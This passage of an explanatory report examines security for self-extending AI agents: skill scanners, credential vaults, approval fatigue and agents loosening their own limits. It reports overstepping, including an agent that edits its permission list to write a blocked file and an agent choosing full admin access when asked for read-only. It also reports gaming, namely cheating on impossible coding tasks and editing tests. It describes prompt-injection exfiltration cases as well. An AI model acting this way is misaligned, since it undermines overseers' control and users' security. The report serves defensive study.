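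### Why the scanner missed so much

Where the scanner did run, it had at least two difficulties. First, the attacker's text had often changed form by the time it became a skill. In one scenario, a document contained an instruction to send login tokens to an outside address. The agent wrote a tidy skill with a function named remote_validate_token, which appeared to check a token and sent it to that address in the process. The obvious warning signs were gone. Second, many legitimate skills also send a token to an outside service, and a scanner can't tell these from malicious skills without knowing where the token is supposed to go. The same problem arises with published skills that leak credentials.

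Other scenarios involved no suspicious code. In several, Hermes gradually collected personal details or filled up its storage. Each saved file could look harmless on its own, because the problem was how much accumulated.

The scanner blocked only one scenario, in which several skills together carried out an unauthorized action. This is encouraging because harmful combinations should be among the hardest cases, but one success is little evidence of how the scanner would handle others.

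### What the 40 scenarios measure

The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves to match threats they had already identified in theory, with ten each for attacks on the agent's behavior, its secrets, its availability and its users' privacy. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a weakness exists, but it can't show how often real attackers would succeed, because none of the scenarios came from real attacks.

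Some of these cases don't need an attacker. In one, a user says that work is overwhelming and that they have trouble sleeping, and Hermes saves a skill that looks for words about the user's mental state. That is intrusive, but it is a different problem from a stolen password. In another, the user asks for a skill that runs automatically and rewrites all the other skills. Hermes writes it, and the researchers count this as an attack on availability.

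A scenario counts as "persisted", and so as a success, once the harmful content is saved, usually as a skill file on disk. It counts even if the agent never loads the skill in a later session, no token reaches a stranger, and no computer runs out of space. The researchers explain how the skill that rewrites other skills could set off more and more reviews until the system stopped responding, but they don't report measuring a slowdown.

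They also don't report how many harmless changes the background review saved. Its purpose is to save things, so it probably saved most of those too. If so, the 40 out of 40 result shows that nothing on this route separates bad changes from good ones. That would still be a serious weakness in an agent that reads web pages and documents from strangers.

OpenClaw's perfect score also needs careful reading, because the test counts a change as blocked while it waits for approval. OpenClaw's queue holds every change, good or bad, until a person approves it, and doesn't detect attacks. Users who approve everything in the queue would let in all 40 attacks.

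OpenClaw and Hermes differ in many ways besides how they learn, although the researchers say their comparison isolates the effect of learning method. For instance, OpenClaw's learning plugin stores what it learns as data that can't run, while Hermes saves code. The two Hermes routes make a cleaner comparison, and the scanner made almost no difference between them. The large gap in the table is between routes that wait for a person's approval and routes that don't. Testing Hermes with its optional review setting on would show whether approval alone explains the gap.

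The paper's description of OpenClaw is also incomplete. It presents OpenClaw as learning only through optional plugins, but OpenClaw runs on Pi, and Bau Lab's OpenClaw agents wrote their own startup script. An agent with a shell can save a script like that without proposing a plugin, so OpenClaw's score covers only plugins, not everything the agent can write.

### Can users get rid of a bad tool?

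Most of the agents described so far store their tools as files or database entries, which a user can delete. Ronacher, for one, regularly throws away skills that are no longer needed. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calls the growth of an agent's capabilities "effectively irreversible," which, taken literally, is wrong for these agents. The paper also explains that changes to text can be undone, whereas nobody can precisely reverse a change to a model's weights, and a tool's code is text. Shao and colleagues likewise recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that developers can return to a safe one.

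Ronacher's habits won't work for everyone, though. A Hermes user may not know that their agent saved a skill in the background, and they have no reason to look for it if it gives good results. For example, the public link in the sharing example could work smoothly for months.

Going back to an earlier point in a conversation may not undo a harmful change to a tool either. In Pi, a repair made on a side branch stays in place when the user returns to the main conversation. A harmful change would too, so the user has to remove or restore the file itself.

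Rebuilding a tool removes some faults more reliably than others. If the agent copied malicious code from an outside project, a new version written without that project should be clean. If the flaw came from the model's own coding patterns, such as checking only the end of a web address, the same model may well write it again. Deleting a skill may also fail if the agent still has the tainted records it learned from, because it could learn the skill again.

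The paper's claim is more convincing as a description of what happens when nobody steps in. Hermes saved the harmful changes without asking anyone, and the researchers found that neither program made saved skills or memories expire. An expiry date would be a simple remedy. A tool unused for three months could stop loading until someone approved it again, although this wouldn't affect a harmful tool in regular use.

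Deleting a tool also doesn't undo what it has done. A user who removes the sharing tool still has to find and close every public link it created, which is much easier if the software kept a record of each call.

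## How can a tool use a key that the model never sees?

Some developers keep keys outside the sandbox, in a separate program that adds the right key to each request on its way out. The tool never holds the key, so even a carelessly written tool can't leak it. Early tests suggest that this keeps the key secret, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing the service. Somebody also has to set up each service in advance, which is awkward when the agent invents its own tools.

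### How the key gets into the request

Developers usually call the separate program a vault, a broker or a proxy. If an agent had to convert an invoice from euros to yen, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Before the task, a person adds the exchange-rate service to the vault. The record holds the key, the service's web address and the part of the request where the service expects to find the key. Kenney and colleagues call this record a connector.
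2. The agent writes the currency tool. The code names the connector and contains no key.
3. The tool runs in the sandbox and sends its request, still without a key, to the trusted program outside.
4. That program compares the address in the request with the one in the record. If they match, it adds the key and sends the request on. If they don't, the key stays where it is.
5. The service returns the rate, the tool multiplies, and the model reads the total in yen.

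The agent's code looks slightly different from the version that reads an environment variable. In this sketch, the two functions stand in for the lines that contact the service:

```python
# The key is in an environment variable
key = os.environ["RATES_API_KEY"]
rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "JPY", key)

# The key is in a vault
rate = fetch_through_vault("exchange-rates", "EUR", "JPY")
```

In the first version, one extra line of code could print the key or send it to another website. In the second, no variable contains the key.

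| | Key in an environment variable | Key added outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model see the key? | Only if code prints it | Only if the service repeats it in a reply |
| Can the tool's code read it? | Yes | No |
| Can other scripts in the sandbox read it? | Generally yes | No |
| Can a prompt injection get the key sent to a stranger? | Yes | No, if the address check works |
| Can a prompt injection make the agent misuse the service? | Yes | Yes |

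Storing a key in a vault isn't enough to get the result in the right-hand column, because many vaults hand the key to the program that asks for it. One of LatticeFlow AI's controls for MCP risks is to store secrets in a vault and supply them only through environment variables when the software runs. This keeps keys out of source code and settings files, and it is reasonable for a server that people have written and reviewed. But if the agent wrote the server, the agent's code can read the key. Many developers don't use even this control. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks still guide them to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

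Encrypted storage has a similar gap. Trail of Bits recommends the credential stores built into modern operating systems over plain files, and these stores protect a key from someone who copies the disk. But in Okta's tests, an OpenClaw agent took a Wi-Fi password from a Mac's credential store because the user had previously allowed permanent access.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes the stricter design for agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys in startup scripts, in .env files and in settings files that any account on the machine could read. In the new design, a small proxy runs in its own container next to each agent and holds all the keys, including the one for the language model. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy a key from the proxy but can send requests through it while they control the agent, so the proxy also limits the destinations, number and size of requests.

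### Sixteen checks on one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. They ran Python code inside its sandbox in two experiments, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, an economic-data service. For each check, they wrote down in advance what a secure vault should do.

| Question | Checks | What they found |
|---|---|---|
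| Could code in the sandbox find the key? | 6 | No key in the 20 environment variables, the 12 usual file locations or the request as the code had prepared it |
| Did the key go to any other service? | 7 | No key reached three echo services or an unrelated service |
| Could the code get credentials from the cloud computer it ran on? | 2 | Both attempts timed out after six seconds |
| Did an authorized request work? | 1 | GitHub accepted it and recognized the account |

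An echo service is a website that sends back whatever it receives. If the vault had attached the key to those requests, the key would have appeared in the replies.

A sandbox with no internet connection would pass most of these checks, since no key can leak from it, so the experiments needed a positive control, a request that had to succeed. The call to GitHub worked although the code supplied no key, so the vault must have added one. The negative controls were requests that had to go out without a key. The requests sent back by the echo services contained no key, and OpenAI's service, which requires one, replied that it hadn't received one.

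All 16 checks passed and no key leaked, but the FRED connector didn't work. As mentioned earlier, it put its key in a header (a labeled line sent along with a request) instead of the web address. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this doesn't count as a failure among the 16. It does weaken the FRED experiment, because no request succeeded there and a vault that never added a key to anything would have given the same results. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem, so the evidence comes mostly from that experiment and its one connector.

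The untested cases include some that attackers would probably try first. A web service can redirect a request to another address, and a vault that followed the redirect with the key attached would send the key to the wrong place. An attacker can also change which computer a domain name leads to after the vault has approved the name. Kenney and colleagues didn't test either case, MCP sessions, browser tools, OAuth token renewal or a service that an attacker had already taken over. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts keys, separates one customer's keys from another's or records their use.

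They also didn't attack an agent that was using the vault. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established set of prompt injections against such an agent. They acknowledge that sixteen hand-picked checks can't give a failure rate. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of the product.

### A university prototype

The closest thing to independent evidence comes from tests of a different system by its own designers. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that adds keys to web requests and runs commands on remote computers for the agent. They compared it with two setups that gave the agent its credentials directly.

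Each setup was tested with scripted prompts designed to make it reveal an API key. Both direct setups revealed it every time, and CapSeal never did. The CapSeal result is mostly expected from its design, because an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have, but it confirms that the prototype has no obvious security hole. When the prompts asked for the login key to a remote computer instead, none of the three setups revealed it.

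Jin and colleagues also tried to get each setup to use a credential outside its permitted scope, such as for a request to the wrong address. They ran about 100 trials per setup, judging by the reported margin of error, and no attempt succeeded. Since the attempts also failed against the unprotected setups, this part of the experiment gives no evidence that CapSeal's restrictions prevent misuse.

The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request on a local test server, a delay too short to notice while waiting for a language model. All the legitimate requests went through.

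### What an agent can do without the key

If PocketOS had kept its hosting token in a vault and given the coding agent that connector for editing web domains, the agent could still have asked the hosting company to delete the storage volume. The vault would have added the token because the request would have gone to the right address.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after a vault was introduced. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplied the two. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and they intend the scores only for deciding what to work on first.

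| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a key into the chat | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through outside content | 25 | 12 |
| The agent's code sends a key to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a key where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages expose a key | 16 | 8 |
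| Someone sets up a connector incorrectly | 9 | 6 |

The scores fall most for key theft. Excess permissions have the highest remaining score, because hiding a key doesn't change what the service allows someone to do with it. Prompt injection has the second highest, because an attacker can direct the agent's actions without seeing a key.

Some of the paper's details are doubtful. It describes these two threats as changing least, but by its own numbers the score for prompt injection falls by 13 points, more than the scores for four of the other threats. The lower score for incorrect setup is also odd given the FRED failure, since a vault adds another place where someone must correctly describe how a service takes its key.

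### Narrower keys

A service can limit what each credential allows, whoever holds it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticizes ordinary API keys because they give broad access and don't prove who is using them. It favors tokens that expire quickly, carry few permissions and work with only one service.

It also mentions DPoP, which ties a token to the program that received it. The program has to prove with each request that it holds a matching secret, so a copied token is useless without that secret. For a tool the agent wrote, the secret would also have to stay outside the sandbox, because otherwise the tool could leak both the token and the secret.

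Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing. A guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security advice, does too, according to Entro Security's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide*. An agent that summarizes GitHub discussions would normally have a read-only connector. When a task required writing, the agent would get a connector with write access and lose it afterwards.

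In 2025, Trail of Bits urged all public web services to support OAuth with short-lived, narrow tokens, but some services, such as a small exchange-rate provider, may still offer only a permanent key with full access. The vault can partly compensate by refusing requests that the key would allow.

### Rules that check each request

Jin and colleagues built this into CapSeal. Their broker checks not only where a request is going but also what it contains. For the currency tool, a developer might set rules like these:

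| Part of the request | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Read only | Changing or deleting anything in the account |
| Address | The provider's own | Sending the key elsewhere |
| Page | Current exchange rates | Opening the billing page |
| Contents | Two three-letter currency codes | Slipping other data into the request |
| Number | 50 a day | Running up a bill |
| Expiry | The end of the session | Use by a forgotten tool next month |

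If a request breaks a rule, the broker refuses it before using the key. The broker checks the rules with ordinary code rather than a model, for example by comparing a page name with a list. A hidden instruction may change what the agent asks for, but it has no effect on this check.

Such rules work best for tools with a narrow job, such as a currency converter, which makes the same kind of request every time. An email tool has to send new text to new people, and no fixed rule can distinguish a message the user wants from one an attacker wants. Kenney and colleagues also require a person to approve the most consequential actions, such as deletions and transfers. The rules cover only requests that pass through the broker. If the user once pasted the same key into a chat, anyone who finds it there can use all of its permissions.

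### Where data can go

Hiding keys does not protect the user's other data. In Corvic's experiments, the sandbox could reach three echo services unrelated to its task. The vault correctly withheld the key from them, but code in the sandbox could presumably have sent them a payroll file. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend a list of permitted destinations as a separate measure.

A list of permitted websites stops data going to unknown ones, but data can still leave through a permitted one. Suppose an agent is allowed to write to GitHub, and an attacker uses prompt injection to make it publish the payroll file in a public project. GitHub is on the list, so the upload goes through and the attacker can read the file. A read-only connector would prevent this, as would a rule limiting the agent to the company's own projects.

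### Turning access off

With a vault, the user can cut off access in two ways. Disabling the connector stops every tool that depends on it, including tools the user has forgotten. Canceling the key with the provider also disables any copies outside the vault. To replace the key, the user can change it in the vault, and saved tools should keep working because they contain the connector's name rather than the key. This is an advantage for an agent with dozens of tools, since someone would otherwise have to find and edit every script and settings file that contains the key.

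In the case Microsoft disclosed in November, the attacker's agent was taking data five minutes after it began looking for a leaked secret. A token that lasts an hour would have expired too late to stop it. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that software should therefore refuse out-of-scope requests itself and reduce an agent's permissions when its behavior changes, without waiting for someone to read a log. Descope, which sells identity software, says organizations rarely have a built-in way to revoke a misbehaving agent's access quickly.

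### What NIST and OWASP advise

Official guidance has moved toward the same combination of measures. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the abuse of identities and privileges among ten risks. Descope quotes OWASP as recommending that each agent have its own identity and receive "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task."

OWASP's separate list of MCP risks, still in beta, ranks exposed secrets and long-lived tokens first. The second entry covers permissions that start out temporary or loosely defined and grow over time, which is particularly relevant to an agent that keeps adding tools.

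In NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in February how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at the start, and what should happen to its permissions when it gains new tools. One concern was that an agent might combine pieces of data into something more sensitive than the user is entitled to see.

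The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST has since published some answers. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and for records that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, which is the reason for putting rules outside the model.

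None of this shows that the measures work. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide, which will include worked examples from its own laboratory. The February paper also focused on companies, which can control their agents more closely than a person running OpenClaw at home. According to the August post, consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure option is also the easy one.

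### Services that nobody set up

A vault works smoothly when developers know which services an agent will use. But when a self-extending agent writes a tool for a service nobody foresaw, the vault has no record of that service and no key for it, so the tool fails.

CapSeal removes part of this difficulty by letting its agent ask for a permission during the task. The agent names the credential, the type of request, the address and the page. The broker then grants the permission, refuses it or requires further approval, so nobody has to foresee the tool. But the credential must already be in the broker's store, and the broker can check the contents of requests only if somebody has defined the permitted format.

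A catalog of ready-made connectors would cover popular services, though probably not a small currency provider. For a service outside the catalog, a person has to open an account, enter the key on a page outside the chat and describe the service to the vault. The agent could draft much of that description, since it has just read the provider's documentation to write the tool.

The agent shouldn't make the final decision on the address, however, because the vault sends the key to whatever address is in the record. If a prompt injection in a web page led the agent to enter an attacker's address, the vault would send the attacker the key even while working as designed. The address should come from a catalog or from a person who has looked it up on the provider's website.

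The agent could more safely decide where in the request the key belongs. If it chose wrongly, as whoever set up the FRED connector did, the key would still go only to the right service, and the agent could read the error and propose a correction. But if the agent put the key in the web address, the key could end up in the service's logs, which often record addresses.

A new tool can also cause trouble when it needs no setup. Suppose a user connects GitHub so that the agent can read bug reports, but the key can also change code. A month later, the agent writes a tool that deletes old branches (parallel versions of the code). The tool works at once, without anyone being asked to approve it, because the connector already exists. The record describes a service, so every tool the agent writes for that service gets the same access.

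Developers could instead create a separate connector for each purpose. The connector for bug reports would have read-only access, so the deletion tool would fail until someone added a connector with write access. The user would have to handle one more request, but it would come just as the agent was about to gain a new power.

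## Who approves a new tool, and what can a reviewer check?

A person who approves a new connector is judging the agent as it is that day. A company might review an agent with 12 tools on Monday and be running one with 15 by Friday. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* points out that a safety guarantee holds only for the version that somebody evaluated. The permissions on record can also stop matching what the agent can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a package and can then do anything the package can do.

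Reviewing each new tool as it appears helps only if the approval applies to the right thing and the reviewer reads the request.

### How an approval goes out of date

Many approvals are tied to a name rather than to the code that runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. If the agent later rewrites the file, the command stays the same, so a saved approval also covers the new code.

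Saved approvals of this kind are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43 percent of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let Claude Code run a general-purpose program such as Python without asking, which in practice allows almost anything. Another 5 percent had a rule that explicitly allowed every command. Hermes Agent's "always" button can similarly save an approval for a whole kind of command, so a user who approves one harmless script may never be asked about the next one.

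An approval can also become outdated even if the tool hasn't changed. Suppose a user approves the currency converter with a key that can only read exchange rates. Months later, they upgrade their account, receive a key that can also change billing details, and store it under the old name, RATES_API_KEY. A check of the converter's code alone won't detect the added permission.

Software can detect changes to a tool after approval by using a hash, a short value calculated from a file's exact contents. If the approval is tied to the hash, it lapses as soon as the agent changes a single character. The hash also has to cover any other files that the tool loads. Changes to what the tool's key allows are harder to detect, because the key's permissions are set on the provider's side. The software would need to record what the key allowed at the time of approval and compare that with what it allows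 now. If the provider has no way for a program to look this up, a person has to check.

### Where to put the checks

| When the check happens | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent writes the tool | A tool nobody needs, or a service the user doesn't want to use | There is no code to inspect yet |
| Before the software loads it | Malicious or careless code, unexpected destinations | Some faults appear only with a real key or unusual data |
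| Before it receives a credential | Access that the tool's job doesn't require | The tool can still misuse access that it does need |
| Before each sensitive call | A bad use of a sound tool, such as a public link to a private report | People get many requests and may approve them by habit |
| At later audits | Forgotten tools, keys with new powers, odd patterns across many calls | The damage may already have happened |

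People seem to take the check before writing more seriously than the others, even though it looks like the weakest. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents and only 3 percent of requests for single actions. Part of that gap must come from people who want a different approach and have no safety concern, and most single actions are harmless. Still, a sentence such as "I'll write a tool that sends your invoices to a document-reading service" is much easier to judge than 80 lines of Python.

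The loading check has to happen before Python imports the file, because importing it runs some of the code. This is also the best time for automated tests, because the software can run them in a sandbox without a real key.

A check at the point where the tool receives a credential can compare the access with what the task requires. Anthropic describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check detected the mismatch and stopped it. A reviewer looking only at the code, or only at a list of cloud roles, could easily have missed the mismatch.

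### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the agent has improved its currency converter so that it can read the total from a scanned invoice. The tool's name and description are the same as before. A useful review screen would put the two versions side by side:

| | Version 1, approved | Version 2, waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Fetches a rate and multiplies | Also uploads the invoice and reads the total from the reply |
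| Declared permissions | Use of RATES_API_KEY | The same key, plus access to the invoices folder |
| Destinations | The exchange-rate provider | The provider and a document-reading service |
| Origin | The agent wrote it for a user's request | The agent rewrote it after reading a web page about invoices |
| Changes | First version | 31 new lines, one new folder, one new destination |

The reviewer can now see that the decision is whether this company wants to send its invoices to the document-reading service. They can also see that a web page influenced the new code, which is a reason to look for a prompt injection.

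The declared permissions and destinations are unverified if the agent wrote them. The software should check them by running the tool in a sandbox and recording which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Better still, it can enforce the declaration, for example by blocking connections to unlisted destinations.

A comparison of versions may also make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who inspected the differences between old and new code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. This doesn't prove that showing the differences helps, because careful people may be more likely both to inspect them and to reject risky actions. The survey also gives a reason to keep the summary short, since 69 percent agreed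 that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce.

### How Hermes Agent decides what to trust

Hermes sorts published skills by where they come from. Nous Research describes four levels:

| Level | Source | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Comes with Hermes | Always trusted |
| Official | Optional skills that Nous Research maintains | The same trust, with no third-party warning |
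| Trusted | Selected publishers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA | A scan, with a more permissive policy |
| Community | Everyone else | A scan; the user can override a milder warning but not a verdict of "dangerous" |

A skill that the agent wrote doesn't fit any of these levels. By default, Hermes saves it without a scan or an approval. Users can turn on a feature that runs a skill's shell commands as soon as the skill loads. Nous Research allows this for the user's own skills but never for community skills. The agent's skills sit in the same folder as the user's and have no record from the hub, so Hermes very likely treats them as the user's own and runs their commands too when the feature is on.

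That trust is risky because a skill the agent wrote can contain a prompt injection that the agent picked up from a web page. Turning on the scanner might not help, since it stopped only one of the 40 test attacks described earlier.

The optional approval setting is more promising. The user can read a full comparison of the old and new text for each queued change, then accept or reject it. In a messaging app the comparison is cut short, so someone reviewing on a phone may miss an important line. The user can also accept everything in the queue with one command.

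Hermes keeps better records of skills written by other people than of skills it writes itself. For a skill from GitHub or a web address, it stores the source, a hash of the contents, the scanner's version and findings, and the time. The user decides only once whether to trust a project folder, but Hermes scans the skills in it before loading them and again whenever their contents change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* tested one version of Hermes and found no record of origin for skills the agent wrote, and no way to roll them back. Nous Research could extend the existing record to those skills, adding the conversation and documents that led to each one.

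Hermes has a maintenance process called the curator, which can archive skills that the agent wrote and hasn't used for some time, according to Nous Research.

### Logs as an audit record

BabyAGI focuses on tracking tools after they go into use. Its call log shows inputs, outputs and which functions triggered others, and BabyAGI can also retrieve earlier versions of a function. If a customer complains about an invoice total from March, someone can look up what convert_invoice received and returned.

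The log records what goes into a function and what comes out, but not everything that happens in between. If convert_invoice also sent a copy of the invoice to a stranger and then returned the correct total, its entry would look normal. To catch this, the auditor would also need a record of network traffic.

A log this complete is also a risk, because it can hold the keys that BabyAGI's retrieval function returns, the text of emails, the contents of invoices and anything else that passes through a function. Developers can reduce the risk by masking known keys before the software logs them, limiting who can read the log and deleting old entries. They should also store the log where the agent can't change it, because BabyAGI's functions run in the same program that keeps the log and could probably alter it.

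In Amazon's warehouse system, tools go through tests and manual review before release, and the logs include the tool's version. If version 3 of a currency converter had a bug, someone could use such logs to find every invoice that version had handled. This process requires staff and test cases with known answers, and a person running Hermes at home usually has neither.

### Do people read what they approve?

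Most of these arrangements depend on somebody reading a request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 21 percent for reading secrets or other sensitive files, and 36 percent for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, as a new currency converter would. Among careful code reviewers, 61 percent said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

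Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

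In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners similar questions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves generously in surveys, so practitioners probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

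Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it was about to replace most of the requests with an automated check. But the decline within a session is hard to dismiss, and it fits what people say in the surveys.

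### The case for fewer requests

Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, while the tester caught one that it missed in only six cases. It performed as well at the end of a long session as at the start. The comparison leaves out how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which matters because people turn off checks that get in their way.

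Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts by an outside testing company succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but he has publicly predicted a disaster with coding agents. The test is weak evidence that auto mode itself helps, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it.

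The bigger concern with self-written tools is that the classifier may not see the code they run. Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command written out in full, but a call to a saved tool may show only a harmless-looking name and a few inputs. An automated reviewer would have to read the tool's code, and read it again after every change.

A team can automate routine approvals and still have a person review sensitive actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

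### The case for more

The best evidence for frequent approval requests comes from people who aren't programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

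With the rules, about 60 percent of the unwanted actions went through, compared with roughly 46 percent under the model's review and 40 percent when people approved each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through themselves. Yan compared the three designs as a whole, so the experiment doesn't establish why people in this group approved more.

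The two studies tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Anthropic's. Yan gave people 18 requests about everyday matters, while Anthropic's testers saw technical commands and sometimes more than 50 requests. People can probably make useful decisions about a few requests written in plain language, though Yan's participants still let through four in ten of the actions they should have stopped.

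For a self-extending agent, a reasonable compromise is to ask a person for approval only when a tool gains something new, such as a key, a destination or the power to delete. An automated check can handle the rest. The reviewer would get one request when the agent first wrote the currency converter and another before version 2 could send invoices to a second company, but none for the hundreds of conversions in between. Nobody has tested this arrangement on self-written tools. It is weakest when a tool already has broad access, because misusing that access wouldn't trigger a new request.

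### Why an agent shouldn't edit its own limits

These checks offer little protection if the agent can switch them off. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes how this can happen without an attack. A user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no write permission. The agent added the folder to its own list of permitted locations, then created the file.

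The agent ran on Dispach, software that gives every agent a tool for changing its own settings. Hossain and Mahmud wrote 12 requests that might tempt a model to loosen its limits. Half described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same Wi-Fi network, and half named the change directly. They ran each request six times with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how often the agent saved a change that loosened its limits:

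| Protection | Request describes a goal | Request names the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| An instruction that lists the forbidden settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| An instruction that describes the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| A check inside the settings tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each of the two written instructions worked only when the user's request was worded similarly, and using both together still let some forbidden changes through. The check inside the settings tool is ordinary code that refuses to change protected settings, so it doesn't depend on wording. Across all the runs with this check, including some with a much smaller model, the models attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded.

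Hossain and Mahmud let the agent change what it can do, such as which tools are on, but not where it may write, who may contact it, or the checks themselves. The owner can loosen those limits only by editing the settings file directly, because the tool can't distinguish the owner's chat messages from a stranger's.

An agent with a shell can edit that file too, and most self-extending agents have a shell. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent could still replace or delete a file that was read-only. Three stronger operating-system protections blocked every method in the test, but they also blocked changes that the user had approved. That is acceptable for permission settings, since they rarely change and a person can edit them from a separate account.

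In Hermes, Nous Research stops the agent's file tools from reading config.yaml but lets them write to it. This file holds the approval mode, the list of commands always allowed and the setting that queues new skills for review. An agent that rewrote it could presumably stop Hermes from asking for approval of its tools. Hermes blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, in its code, and no setting overrides that block.

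The tests that a new tool must pass need the same protection. If the currency converter fails a test and the agent can edit both the converter and the test, changing the expected answer may be easier than fixing the code. This is a realistic worry because Claude Opus 4.6 has a record of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

### Who answers for a self-written tool?

Wu and colleagues assume that developers are responsible for the code their agents write and the actions the agents take. This is reasonable for a programmer who asked for a tool and can read it, but less convincing for someone who asked Hermes for a total in yen and doesn't know that it saved a skill. The company that made the agent chose to have it save skills without asking, another company trained the model that wrote the code, and someone else may have supplied the key.

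OpenAI advises companies to distinguish an agent from the person responsible for it, which implies that there should be such a person. A company can apply the same idea to tools by recording who owns each one, who approved its current version and whose credential it uses. If the owner leaves, the tool should stop loading until someone else takes it over.

Naming an owner may also make people more cautious. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who were less willing to give AI autonomy in work where they were responsible for the outcome. But owners can only answer for what they can trace, and just 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' own survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.
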